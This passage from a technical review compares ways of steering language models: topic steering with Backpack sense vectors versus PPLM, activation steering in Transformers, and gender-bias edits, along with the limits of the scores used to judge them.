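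| Top 5% | 40,206 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Next 15% | 120,617 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Next 20% | 160,822 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Remaining 60% | 482,467 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two groups have the same multiplier at every strength, so the cut at 0.95 has no effect in practice.

During generation, the model multiplies each sense weight by the multiplier for that sense:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ δₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

This has the same effect as scaling the sense vectors themselves.

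The method gives about 322,000 senses a multiplier above 1, an average of 6.4 of the 16 senses of each token. By comparison, the largest gender edit changes at most 160 senses. Because the method selects senses by rank, it boosts 40% of them whatever the topic is. It seems unlikely that 322,000 senses have much to do with gaming. Many in the lowest boosted group probably raise the logits of the topic words only slightly, and the method doesn't prevent some from lowering them a little.

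An edit to "nurse" is guaranteed not to affect texts without that word. That guarantee doesn't help here, because practically every text contains words with boosted senses. The direct effect is still easy to calculate by adding up the separate effects of all the boosted senses.

Suppose that the senses to be boosted for the topic of sport add 2 to the log-odds of "match" over "meeting", and the other senses subtract 1. "Match" is then about 2.7 times as likely as "meeting". Multiplying all the boosted senses by 2.2 raises their contribution to 4.4, which makes "match" about 30 times as likely. The multiplier also strengthens effects unrelated to sport. If the boosted senses add 1 to the log-odds of "the" over "a", and the other senses add nothing, the odds of "the" over "a" rise from 2.7 to 1 to 9 to 1.

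Some senses affect grammar, so boosting many senses at once could disturb it. In *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a student project for a Stanford course, Chen and Kim found that sense 5 of "the" strongly lowers the logits of plural verbs. When they multiplied this sense by numbers between −0.5 and 2 in sentences like "the authors laugh and smile", higher values moved the model towards singular verbs and lower values towards plural ones. If a topic list happened to put this sense among the top 20%, steering at strength 2 would also favour singular verbs. One of the steered samples from 2023 begins "Flickr advertisers is nothing new", but a model this small also makes such mistakes without steering.

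### How the multipliers fade

Steering can feed on itself. Once the model has written "fashion", the senses of that word favour more words about fashion, and each of those brings in more senses of the same kind. Hewitt and colleagues therefore let each multiplier fall back towards 1 as the text takes up the words that the sense promotes. For a sense of the word at position j, they first add up its positive projections on all the words written so far:

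a = Σᵢ max(projection of the sense on xᵢ, 0)

From this they calculate a number b, which decides how much of the boost remains:

b = σ(6 − f · a) × (1 + j) / 100

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and f is 7.5 divided by the largest multiplier in use. At strength 2, f is therefore about 3.4. The last step, as printed, is

faded δ = b · δ + (1 − a) · 1

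This can't be the intended formula. The total a has no upper limit, so the multiplier would soon become a large negative number, and the method would turn the topic's own senses against it. Hewitt and colleagues describe the step in words as a blend of the full multiplier and 1, weighted by b, which gives

faded δ = b · δ + (1 − b) · 1

The second "a" in the printed equation is almost certainly a slip for "b". The released code would be the way to confirm this.

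With the corrected formula, a sense with a starting multiplier of 2.2, belonging to roughly the hundredth word of a text, behaves as follows:

| Total of positive projections (a) | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.12 |
| 1.76 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.02 |

The boost barely changes at first and then disappears quickly. It also depends on the word's position through the factor (1 + j)/100. Even if the text contains nothing that the sense promotes, the multiplier is only about 1.12 for the tenth word and 1.60 for the fiftieth. Hewitt and colleagues added this factor to favour recent words, but it also makes the steering start weak and grow as the text gets longer. Past the hundredth word, the factor exceeds 1 and the multiplier can exceed its starting value, reaching about 3.4 at the two-hundredth. The printed samples are only about a hundred tokens long, so this problem may never have come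 up.

The total a is a second oddity, and harder to explain. It counts every word that the sense favours, including words unrelated to the topic, and it never goes down. The projections can also be large. Sense 10 of "nurse" has a projection of 12.21 on "professional", so under this formula a single "professional" anywhere in the text would remove that sense's boost entirely. Taken literally, the formula would switch off most of the steering within a few words. Yet the method steers well, so the program may first divide the projections by their maximum, as the scoring step does, though Hewitt and colleagues don't mention this.

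### PPLM, the method for comparison

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPLM, a method for steering a trained Transformer without training it further. PPLM also accepts a list of topic words, but uses them very differently.

Before choosing each new token, PPLM runs the Transformer and adds up the probabilities of the listed words. It then calculates a gradient, the direction of change in the Transformer's internal states that raises this total fastest. It moves the states a small step in that direction, runs the model again from the altered states, and repeats the procedure a few times (three in the example command supplied with Dathathri and colleagues' code). A penalty discourages predictions that stray far from the original ones.

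The step size sets how strongly PPLM steers the text, and a step size of zero leaves the model unchanged. A classifier can replace the word list, as *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains, which lets users control properties such as sentiment that a word list captures poorly. More than 200 papers had cited PPLM by the time of that review, so it was a natural choice for a comparison in 2023.

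PPLM has to work backwards through the network several times for every token it writes. The Backpack method only multiplies weights that the model has already computed. Hewitt and colleagues call PPLM considerably slower, though they give no timings for either method. (Later ways of steering Transformers avoid most of this cost by adding a vector computed in advance.)

PPLM raises the probability of the listed words, and other words about the topic become likelier only if the same change to the model's state happens to favour them. The Backpack method gives more weight to whole senses, which also makes the other words they promote likelier. In principle, this should produce text about sports that doesn't keep repeating the word "sports".

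### What the evaluation measured

Hewitt and colleagues took 17 topics from a classifier that Antypas and colleagues built in 2022 to sort tweets, and used the words in each topic's label as its word list. They generated 500 texts per topic at each steering strength, from the 170-million-parameter Backpack with sense steering and from their 124-million-parameter Transformer with PPLM. A text counted as a success if the classifier gave the intended topic a probability above 50%.

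A model could pass this test by writing "sports" over and over, so "Backpack Language Models" also reports two other measurements. One is how often the words on the topic's list appeared in the text. The other is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human ones. MAUVE uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, groups similar vectors into clusters, and compares how the two collections are spread over the clusters. A score near 1 means they are spread almost identically, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Incoherent text lowers the score, and so does fluent text that lacks variety. The human texts came from held-out pages of OpenWebText.

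| Method | Texts on topic | Words from the topic list | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unsteered | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| PPLM, step size 0.01 | 8.4% | 0.1% | 0.94 |
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step size 0.05 | 30.3% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unsteered | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
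| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

The fairest comparison is between settings that put about the same share of texts on topic. The Backpack at strength 2 and the Transformer with PPLM at a step size of 0.04 each raised that share by about 17 percentage points, but the Backpack's MAUVE score fell by 0.02 while the Transformer's fell by 0.14. No PPLM setting closely matches the Backpack's share at strength 3, but linear interpolation between the two nearest settings gives PPLM a MAUVE score of about 0.48 at that share, compared with 0.83 for the Backpack.

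PPLM reached a higher success rate, 40.8%, but at that point its text had little in common with ordinary web pages, and nearly one word in five came from the topic list. Hewitt and colleagues tested sense steering only up to strength 3, where almost two texts in three still missed the topic. It isn't known whether a higher strength could match PPLM's rate or how it would affect the text.

Sampling error can't explain these differences. Each row is based on about 8,500 texts, so the sampling error of the success rates is around half a percentage point. But the comparison uses only one trained model of each kind. The success rates are also averages over all the topics, so a few easy topics may account for much of the gain.

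Successful steering also lowers the MAUVE score somewhat. Real web pages aren't spread evenly over 17 topics, so even perfect steering with flawless prose would produce a collection unlike OpenWebText. The fall from 0.92 to 0.83 therefore overstates how much worse the Backpack's writing became. The two methods can still be compared, because the effect should be about equal for both when they put the same share of texts on topic.

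The test may have disadvantaged PPLM in other ways. Hewitt and colleagues report varying only its step size, but the method has several other settings, including the strength of the penalty that keeps predictions close to the original. The short lists were probably also a handicap. When the list contains only "gaming", PPLM's objective rises fastest if the model writes that word, whereas a list of fifty related words would have provided many more ways to raise the objective. The Backpack method depends less on the length of the list because the senses already bring in related words.

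Simpler baselines would also have been useful, such as adding a fixed amount at every step to the logits of the topic words and the words most closely related to them, or beginning each text with a sentence about the topic. Neither needs gradients or sense vectors, and without these baselines it's hard to know how much of the Backpack's result depends on its architecture.

### What the steered text looks like

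For 15 of the topics, Hewitt and colleagues print the first text the classifier accepted from each method, using strength 2 and a step size of 0.04. They skipped only one accepted text, because of its content, so the samples fairly represent what counted as a success.

The better generated texts read like slightly confused web pages. The Backpack's text for music begins "David has been a staunch critic of music culture" and continues with a musician's opinions until it breaks off. PPLM's text for gaming also starts sensibly, but by the end it includes the phrase "special moments like gaming gaming days and gaming gaming".

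The Backpack also repeats itself. Its text for fashion contains the run "fashion week fashion style month fashion fashion style" and uses the word "fashion" about twenty times before moving on to a costume and then to comic books. The fading multipliers are meant to stop such loops, but they didn't stop this one for some time.

Its text for food and dining drifts off topic instead. It opens with food trucks and food processors, turns to the working conditions of healthcare workers, and ends with a fatal shooting. The classifier still accepted it. The 24.3% success rate therefore includes texts that mention their topic and then leave it, as well as texts that repeat its name. Both methods' successes include such texts, but PPLM uses the listed words more heavily, which suggests that more of its successes are repetitive.

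### Sharper predictions and a student revision

The multipliers can also make the model's predictions more certain, even when the choice of word has nothing to do with the topic. This follows from the arithmetic, but Hewitt and colleagues don't discuss it, and nobody seems to have measured it. If every sense in a text had a multiplier of 2.2, every logit would be 2.2 times as large. The candidate words would stay in the same order, but odds of 3 to 1 would become about 11 to 1. This is the same as lowering the temperature, a number by which many programs divide the logits before softmax to make a model's choices more or less predictable. The actual method boosts only some of the senses, and the boosts fade, so the effect is weaker and varies from one prediction to the next. It occurs wherever the boosted senses raise the scores of the same words as the rest of the sum.

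Chen and Kim noticed the extreme case. As the multipliers grow without limit, the model ends up giving all its probability to a single token, instead of following the spread of words that the boosted sense favours. They proposed dividing the weighted sum by

√( average of δ² over all the senses of all the words in the text )

If all the multipliers are 1, the divisor is 1 and nothing changes. A rough estimate of the divisor at strength 2 is 1.42, which ignores the fading and assumes that the senses in a text fall into the four groups in the same proportions as in the whole vocabulary. Dividing by 1.42 changes the multipliers 2.2, 1.5 and 1 to 1.55, 1.06 and 0.70, so the revised method turns the topic's senses up less and the unrelated ones down.

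Chen and Kim kept the same Backpack, the same multipliers and the same fading, and compared the results with those of the original method:

| Strength | Texts on topic, original | Texts on topic, revised | Topic-list words, original | Topic-list words, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 13.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 24.3% | 30.8% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 42.8% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

The revised version produced more on-topic texts at every strength, and at strength 3 it exceeded PPLM's best result while using the listed words far less often. John Hewitt mentored this course project, so it isn't an independent check. The write-up also has 21 topics where the published paper has 17, even though the two give identical figures for the original method.

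The divisor is a single number for each prediction, so it can't change the ranking of possible next words. At each step, the revised method differs from the original only in temperature. The gain of 6.5 points at strength 2 must therefore come from flatter predictions, which give less likely words a better chance. Some of those words are out of place, but others belong to the topic, and once the model generates one of these, its senses make more topic words likely. Hewitt and colleagues sampled from the full distribution in their tests, without excluding unlikely words. Under those conditions, flattening a small model's predictions can easily make its text less coherent.

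MAUVE scores would show whether that happened, but technical problems and lack of time kept Chen and Kim from calculating them. The scores would also help explain the original result. Sharper predictions produce fewer stray words, so the Backpack may have kept a MAUVE score of 0.90 at strength 2 partly because the multipliers lowered its temperature, an advantage PPLM did not have. Researchers could settle this by measuring MAUVE for the revised version and by boosting a random 40% of the senses to see what sharpening does without a topic.

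## Activation steering in Transformers, and sense vectors added to them

PPLM recalculates its change to a Transformer's internal states for every token the model generates, while activation steering computes a single vector once from example texts, then adds it to the internal state whenever the model runs. Activation steering needs no special architecture, and researchers have tried versions of it on Transformers with up to 70 billion parameters, 200 times the size of the largest Backpack in the pronoun experiments.

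### Computing and adding the vector

Suppose an editor wants a model to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The editor collects some texts that mention the bridge and some that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records its internal states at one chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average state on texts with the concept) − (average state on texts without it)

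From then on, the model adds a multiple of v at that layer while it processes new text:

new state = old state + c · v

The number c sets the strength, and a negative c steers the model away from the concept. Some variants pair texts that differ in one respect, such as whether the opening line tells the model it is accepting or prejudiced. The editor then uses the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

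A sense edit is closely related to activation steering because it also adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a state. In a Backpack, the text determines the size of the addition through the sense weight, and the logits are a linear function of the resulting state. In a steered Transformer, the editor chooses the size, and the resulting state usually passes through more nonlinear layers before the logits.

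### What the later layers do

Each layer of a Transformer reads the current state and adds its own result to it. Write h for the state at the steered layer and R(h) for everything that the later layers add. Then

change in the final state = c · v + [ R(h + c·v) − R(h) ]

The first term is the same in every text, but the part in brackets depends on h, which varies with the text. It also depends on the other positions, because later layers copy information between positions and the editor has usually changed the states there too. The editor therefore has to run the model on each text to find its value. The later layers can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of the added vector, and doubling c doesn't necessarily double the effect.

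When a Backpack had a single nonlinear network after the weighted sum, the calculated contributions were typically off by nearly half. A steering vector added in the middle of a large Transformer passes through more than a dozen layers, each containing a nonlinear network.

An editor can reduce the problem by adding the vector nearer the output. After the last layer, most Transformers only normalise the state, dividing it by its overall size, before they compute the logits. This step still depends on the text. If a state has length 10 and the editor adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the new length is 11.2, so normalisation shrinks every other contribution to the logits by about 11%. If the editor adds the vector after the normalisation, the uncertainty disappears:

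change in the log-odds of a against b = c · v·(E(a) − E(b))

This formula is simpler than the one for a sense edit because it contains no sense weight. The drawback is that the log-odds of "he" against "she" move by the same amount after every text, whether it is about a nurse, a CEO or a grandfather.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a change of this kind on Llama-2-7B, a Transformer from Meta. The experiment altered the state once, just before the matrix that produces the logits, to try to switch the gender it encoded. Adding a vector made words of the target gender more probable than words of the original gender in 92.6% of cases. A classifier could still identify the person's profession from the altered state 56.2% of the time, the same as before the change.

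A new classifier could also identify the original gender from 99.3% of the altered states, up from 78.1%, probably because the addition moved the male and female states past each other without mixing them. The paper's own nonlinear method switched the preference in 99.2% of cases and lowered the classifier's accuracy on gender to 63.3%, but accuracy on profession also fell, to 49.5%. A method scores well on this test by switching the preference from one gender to the other, so a high score doesn't mean that it can make the two equally likely.

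In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) added difference vectors at two depths in each of two Gemma-2 models from Google. On a scale from 0 to 2, the vectors scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. In the larger model, they scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. The earlier layers gave better text overall, perhaps because the model had more layers left to work the concept into a sensible answer. Steering was more predictable at the later layers, where the concept became more prominent fairly steadily as the strength increased. At the earlier layers, its prominence rose and then fell.

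### What an editor has to know, and where the edit acts

Editing a Backpack requires a list of words and a way to choose their senses. Choosing a gender sense from the projections requires no example texts, although sense finetuning uses some. Steering a Transformer requires contrasting texts and a choice of layer, strength and the positions at which to add the vector. In practice, researchers choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Wu and colleagues, for example, tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best.

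Activation steering doesn't require the editor to know which words are associated with a behaviour. This helps with behaviours like dishonesty, which a short list of words can't capture. Someone editing a Backpack to reduce gender bias has to list "nurse", "Nurse" and "nurses" separately, while a steering vector may affect all three, along with professions the editor didn't list.

The same breadth makes side effects harder to contain. A steering vector added at every position affects predictions in every text, including a recipe or a page of computer code, whereas editing a sense of "nurse" can't change predictions in a fixed text that lacks the word. An editor could get the same guarantee by adding the vector only where "nurse" occurs, but in texts that contain the word, the later layers would still spread the change in ways the editor couldn't calculate beforehand.

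The two methods differ less in permanence. An editor can make a sense edit permanent or apply it only while the model runs. Editors normally apply activation steering while the model runs, so they can adjust its strength for each request. But a vector that is always added at the same layer is a constant, so an editor could store it permanently too.

Model size is the clearest practical difference. The pronoun edits in English Backpacks used models of 70 to 350 million parameters, while most tests of activation steering use Transformers with billions. Because these Transformers can follow instructions and answer exam questions, researchers have far more ways to detect side effects in them than in a small Backpack.

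### How reliably steering works

Wu and colleagues compared steering with ordinary alternatives on 500 concepts. They used 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. At test time, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while also expressing the concept. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

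The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets 0. Wu and colleagues also tested most of the methods on detecting the concept in a text, where a score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect detection.

| Method | Steering score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
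| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting the model worked best. The difference of averages scored just over a quarter as high, even though Wu and colleagues chose its strength separately for each concept. Increasing the strength always made the answers less relevant to the instructions, whichever steering method they used.

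The linear probe, a vector trained only to detect a concept, detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering. A direction in a Transformer's internal states can reliably indicate that a concept is present, yet adding it can fail to make the model express that concept. A sense vector's projection avoids this problem because it gives the vector's direct effect on the model's output.

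*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes Wu and colleagues' ranking of sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines, and tests this on the larger Gemma-2 model. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that inaccurate descriptions of what the features represent lowered the autoencoders' original score. Neither point changes the gap between the difference of averages and prompting, which matters more here because most people use "steering vector" to mean a difference of averages.

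Results also vary widely between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of them uses a difference between contrasting texts, so the results bear on the reliability of changing internal states in general. Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and it is added to the model's state. A task vector is a whole internal state taken from such a prompt that replaces the model's state at one layer.

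The tasks were simple, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. Da Silva and colleagues counted how often a vector brought a model given no examples to at least 90% of the accuracy it reached with five. With the usual settings, function vectors did so in 20% of the combinations of model and task. This rose to 52% after an extensive search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads. Task vectors did so in 35%. The best layer differed widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

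The third method, DoLa, compares a late layer's predictions with an earlier layer's to make answers more factual. On a test of truthfulness, it clearly helped the first-generation Llama models, on which its inventors had reported results, and it also helped Pythia. Most of the other models improved little or not at all, and a few became slightly worse.

Steering can vary just as much from one text to the next in a single model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. Every type worked on average, but the effect varied widely and was often the opposite of the intended one. Steering worked better when the differences between the training pairs pointed in similar directions. An editor can use this to spot unpromising vectors early, but not to predict which new texts will respond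 badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds, from a review of earlier work, that steering vectors often transfer poorly to prompts worded differently from the ones that produced them.

The non-negative weights of a softmax Backpack rule out one cause of such reversals, but this alone doesn't show that sense edits work reliably, and nobody has tested them on anything close to 36 models.

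How much steering damages general ability depends mostly on its strength and on what the vector encodes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that accuracy on two standard tests of knowledge typically changed by less than 5%, even though the same vectors made it easier to get unsafe answers from the models. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their form, regardless of whether the content was believable. Fluency mostly held up at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and fell significantly from 0.8 upward. Factual knowledge, which relies on the use of content that the vector was meant to suppress, dropped sharply, while formal logic often held up better.

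### Steering gender, with general ability measured

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, steered the Transformer Mistral 7B Instruct away from several kinds of social bias. For each kind, they computed a vector from 300 pairs of multiple-choice questions, in which one version ended with a less stereotyped answer than the other. The questions came from BBQ, a collection in which half of the questions give too little information for a definite answer, so the correct response to those is that one can't tell.

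Steering raised accuracy on BBQ's gender questions from 53.0 to 67.0. With 600 test questions for each kind of bias, sampling error is about 2 points, so chance doesn't explain the gain. But the steering vector also came from BBQ data. On StereoSet, a separate test that rewards both fluency and avoiding stereotypes, steering raised the gender score only from 58.2 to 62.5, while fine-tuning with LoRA reached 72.6.

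Steering lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by 3.9%, while fine-tuning lowered it by 23.4%. Such a large drop suggests that the fine-tuning was poorly set up. Siddique and colleagues trained on the same small set of questions and describe no penalty for changing the model's other predictions. Hewitt and colleagues had used such a penalty in 2024.

The 3.9% loss also shows a drawback of applying an edit everywhere. Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with gender, but the model still adds the vector when answering them. Siddique and colleagues chose a strength of 1.6 because it worked best on their validation questions, and higher strengths reduced accuracy even on the bias test. An editor could choose a lower strength and give up some of the improvement.

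Another weakness of a steering vector for gender, when the goal is balance, is that it can push the model toward the same pronoun for different occupations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always chooses "he" or "she", and chooses "he" for a doctor 65% of the time and "she" for a nurse 65% of the time. Adding a vector that raises the log-odds of "he" by 2 in both cases makes the model choose "he" 93% of the time for the doctor and 80% of the time for the nurse.

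Whether the bias has fallen depends on the score. If the nurse's result counts as negative, because it now contradicts the stereotype, the average gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices drops from 0.30 to 0.13. Someone who saw only this score would think the edit had worked, but the average gap rises from 0.30 to 0.73 if we ignore the sign for each profession.

Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, report that existing steering methods lower the overall stereotype gap but often worsen the bias measured separately for each occupation. The pronoun scores in the Backpack experiments do not depend on the direction of each preference, so they would have shown this problem.

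Monteiro Paes and colleagues then trained the steering itself to balance stereotyped and non-stereotyped choices. Their method learns by trial and error how to rescale and shift the internal activations. It penalises a choice that follows the model's more common pattern for that occupation, whether stereotyped or not, and rewards one that goes against it. Training therefore stops favouring either pattern once the two are equally common. Limiting the KL divergence from the original model restrains side effects. They report a better balance between fairness and general ability than earlier steering methods achieved, in text models and in models that also process images, while changing less than 0.005% of the parameters.

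*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses the test closest to the Backpack pronoun experiments. A steered model fills in the missing pronoun in sentences such as one where a surgeon reassures a patient, and the score is the difference between the probabilities of the female and male pronouns. Gender-neutral pronouns count towards the total, so the score reflects probability that moves to "they". The Backpack scores do not account for this.

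No published study seems to have compared sense edits with activation steering on the same model and test. The steering results above come from different tests and from models about 20 to 100 times the size of the edited Backpacks, so they can't be ranked against the Backpack results. A Backpack would be convenient for this comparison because the direct effect of each change would be exact. A researcher could edit the gender sense of "nurse" in one copy, add a gender vector to o in another, and compare how much each change damages the model when both leave the same amount of bias.

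### Adding sense vectors to a frozen Transformer

Cruz and Aji did compare a sense edit with a change to an ordinary internal state in one model, though the task wasn't about gender and the change wasn't a contrastive steering vector. After their attempts to convert SmolLM2-360M into a Backpack had ruined its predictions, they kept the whole Transformer and added sense vectors alongside it. They call the method ACROS. In the notation used for Backpacks:

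final state = B + g · Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here B is the original Transformer's final state, the sum is a Backpack's weighted sum of sense vectors, and g is a single learned number called the gate. The gate starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the original. Training freezes the original parameters and adjusts only the gate, the network that generates the sense vectors, and the small layer that computes their weights. These add 131 million parameters to the original 362 million. Each token in the text gets 32 sense vectors.

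Cruz and Aji trained the new parts on about 10.5 billion tokens of web text, partly to predict the next token and partly to match the original model's predictions. Another loss term discouraged a token's sense vectors from pointing the same way. Perplexity was 25.1 before training and 25.09 after, and recall of facts was essentially unchanged. They got similar results with two other small Transformers, Pythia-410M and OPT-350M, and also tried a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

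The design keeps two useful properties of a Backpack. The direct effect of multiplying a sense by b is still exact:

change in the logit of a = g · (b − 1) · α · C(x)ₗ·E(a)

And an edit to a word's sense vectors still can't affect a fixed text that doesn't contain the word.

Editing sense vectors can change less in this design, because any gender bias in the original Transformer is in B, and sense edits cannot remove it from there. The added sum is also small. In the 360-million-parameter model, the gate ended at −0.051 and the sense contribution was about 1.7% of the size of the original state. Removing a gender sense of "nurse" would therefore probably leave nearly all of the bias in place. An editor would have to greatly amplify some sense to counteract B, and nobody has reported trying this. Because the gate is negative, strengthening a sense lowers the logits of the tokens on which it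 has positive projections, so the editor would also have to reverse the usual interpretation of those projections.

Cruz and Aji tested the senses on word substitution, using 5,161 examples from CoInCo, a collection of sentences in which people suggested replacements for particular words. They gave the model each sentence and a prompt asking for a substitute. They then multiplied one sense of the target word by 1.2 and measured the change in the log-probability of the human suggestions, weighted by how many people had made each one.

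| Sense chosen by | Average change in log-probability | Cases with an increase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the human answers | +0.00164 | 100% | 0.00000057 |
| The model's own top predictions | +0.00111 | 89.8% | 0.00000071 |
| Chance | −0.00001 | 50.6% | 0.00000011 |

The first row is weak evidence. A randomly chosen sense helps about half the time, so at least one of 32 senses will almost always help, and this method uses the answers to pick it. The second row is better evidence because its method uses only information an editor would have. It shows that an editor can usually find a sense that moves the prediction in the right direction.

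However, the change is tiny. An increase of 0.00164 in log-probability raises a probability of 10% to about 10.02%. By comparison, halving the gender senses in Skianis and colleagues' Backpacks changed the log-odds of the two pronouns by 0.08 to 0.32 on average. Cruz and Aji deliberately chose a small boost to limit the damage, and they present the results as a diagnosis of what the senses do, not as a practical editing tool.

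For comparison, Cruz and Aji searched the model's ordinary hidden state for the single number that most increased the human suggestions when changed by the same overall amount. Changing that number had 6.2 times the effect of the best sense edit and 31 times the KL divergence. They conclude that editing ordinary hidden states steers the model more strongly but less precisely than editing senses.

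The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the averages. For changes this small, the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that size. Making the sense edit 6.2 times as strong would match the hidden-state edit's effect, but would multiply the sense edit's divergence by about 39, to 0.000022. The hidden-state edit's divergence was 0.000018, so the two would have about the same divergence for the same effect, with the hidden-state edit's slightly lower.

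The search gave the hidden state an advantage, since it could choose among 960 numbers and two directions, while the sense edit had 32 options. Even so, the sense edit has not been shown to be more precise. The senses have a clearer advantage in organisation, because each belongs to a particular word and its contribution is easy to isolate.

The results also weakened with scale. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effect of the best sense fell to 0.00089 and the gate closed to −0.018. Cruz and Aji suggest that the added vectors help a better Transformer less, so training makes less use of them. They propose training objectives that reward a more open gate, but haven't tested them. Without some such change, the senses in larger models may have effects that can be calculated exactly but are too small to be useful.

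### Reading senses from attention heads

A Transformer already contains something like sense vectors, which raises the question of whether any extra training is necessary. Each attention head multiplies the states it reads by one matrix, W_V, adds them up with weights that depend on the text, and multiplies the result by another matrix, W_O. In the first layer, before any context has entered, the state for a word is essentially its embedding. The head's output is then a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

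sense vector of x for a head = W_O W_V E(x)

This is the Backpack form, with one sense per head. Skianis and colleagues applied the formula to every head in trained Transformers, including those in later layers, and compared the vectors with human ratings of word similarity. On SimLex-999, the best of 64 heads in an eight-layer Transformer reached a correlation of 0.365, and the best of 112 heads in a fourteen-layer one reached 0.322. The best of the sixteen learned senses in a differential Backpack reached 0.441. The heads did worse even though there were many more of them to choose from. Even the Backpacks' plain word embeddings scored about 0.37.

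The vectors also describe only a small part of what the Transformer does. The output rebuilt from them has a relative error of 0.85, close to the error of 1 that an output of all zeros would have. Someone who changed the vector that a head assigns to "nurse" would know how the change affects this partial reconstruction, but very little about how it affects the model.

Training helped in this comparison, but it doesn't guarantee better senses. On WordSim-353, an older set of rated word pairs, the best learned sense in the differential Backpack reached 0.731 and the best attention head 0.552. The best of the senses that Cruz and Aji trained alongside SmolLM2-360M reached only 0.487, though the models and training texts differ, so this score can't be fairly compared with the other two. It may be lower because a Backpack has to make all its predictions through its sense vectors, while the frozen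 Transformer predicts almost as well without them.

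## Gender edits outside the pronoun test

Researchers have judged nearly every gender edit to a Backpack by the odds of "he" against "she" after a job title. Those odds are easy to measure, but the main concern is that a model will treat people differently because of their gender, for example when it ranks search results. A better pronoun score doesn't guarantee fairer treatment. Only one published experiment seems to have tested gender edits to a Backpack on a practical task. Different pronoun scores also sometimes give conflicting results about whether an edit has worked.

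### Three scores that can disagree

The 2023, 2024 and 2026 experiments each converted the pronoun odds into a score differently. Suppose a test contains three words. Before an edit, one pronoun is 10 times as likely as the other after the first word, and 1.4 times as likely after each of the other two. The edit changes these ratios to 4, 1.6 and 1.6.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio (2023) | 4.27 | 2.40 |
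| Average size of the log-odds (2026) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Share of words with a ratio below 1.5 (2024) | two thirds | none |

The edit removes 57% of the excess over 1 on the 2023 score and 22% of the bias on the 2026 score. On the 2024 score, the model is mostly acceptable before the edit but fails on every word after it.

Overshooting could easily produce this pattern if an edit strong enough for the first word turns a slight preference for "she" after the other words into a slightly larger preference for "he".

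The average ratio and the average log-odds can also move in opposite directions. If ratios of 10, 2 and 2 become 7, 3 and 3, the average ratio falls from 4.67 to 4.33, while the average log-odds rise from 1.23 to 1.38. The average ratio is useful when extreme stereotypes matter most, while the pass rate is better when the goal is to have as many words as possible nearly balanced.

Printing the ratio for every word avoids the choice. Sun and Hewitt did this for four words in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, after turning down sense 15 of one character in each word:

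| Word | Unedited | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 士兵 (soldier) | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
| 警察 (police) | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| 演员 (actor) | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| 教师 (teacher) | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

Removing the sense lowers the average ratio for the four words from 22.8 to 9.6. About 97% of that drop comes from "soldier" and "police", and the ratios for the other two words change little. A few words may also account for most of the change in the published English averages.

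### What a pronoun score leaves out

All three scores measure only "he" and "she", so they can't detect a change in the probability of "they". They also can't show whether a model goes on to name the nurse Mary and the engineer John.

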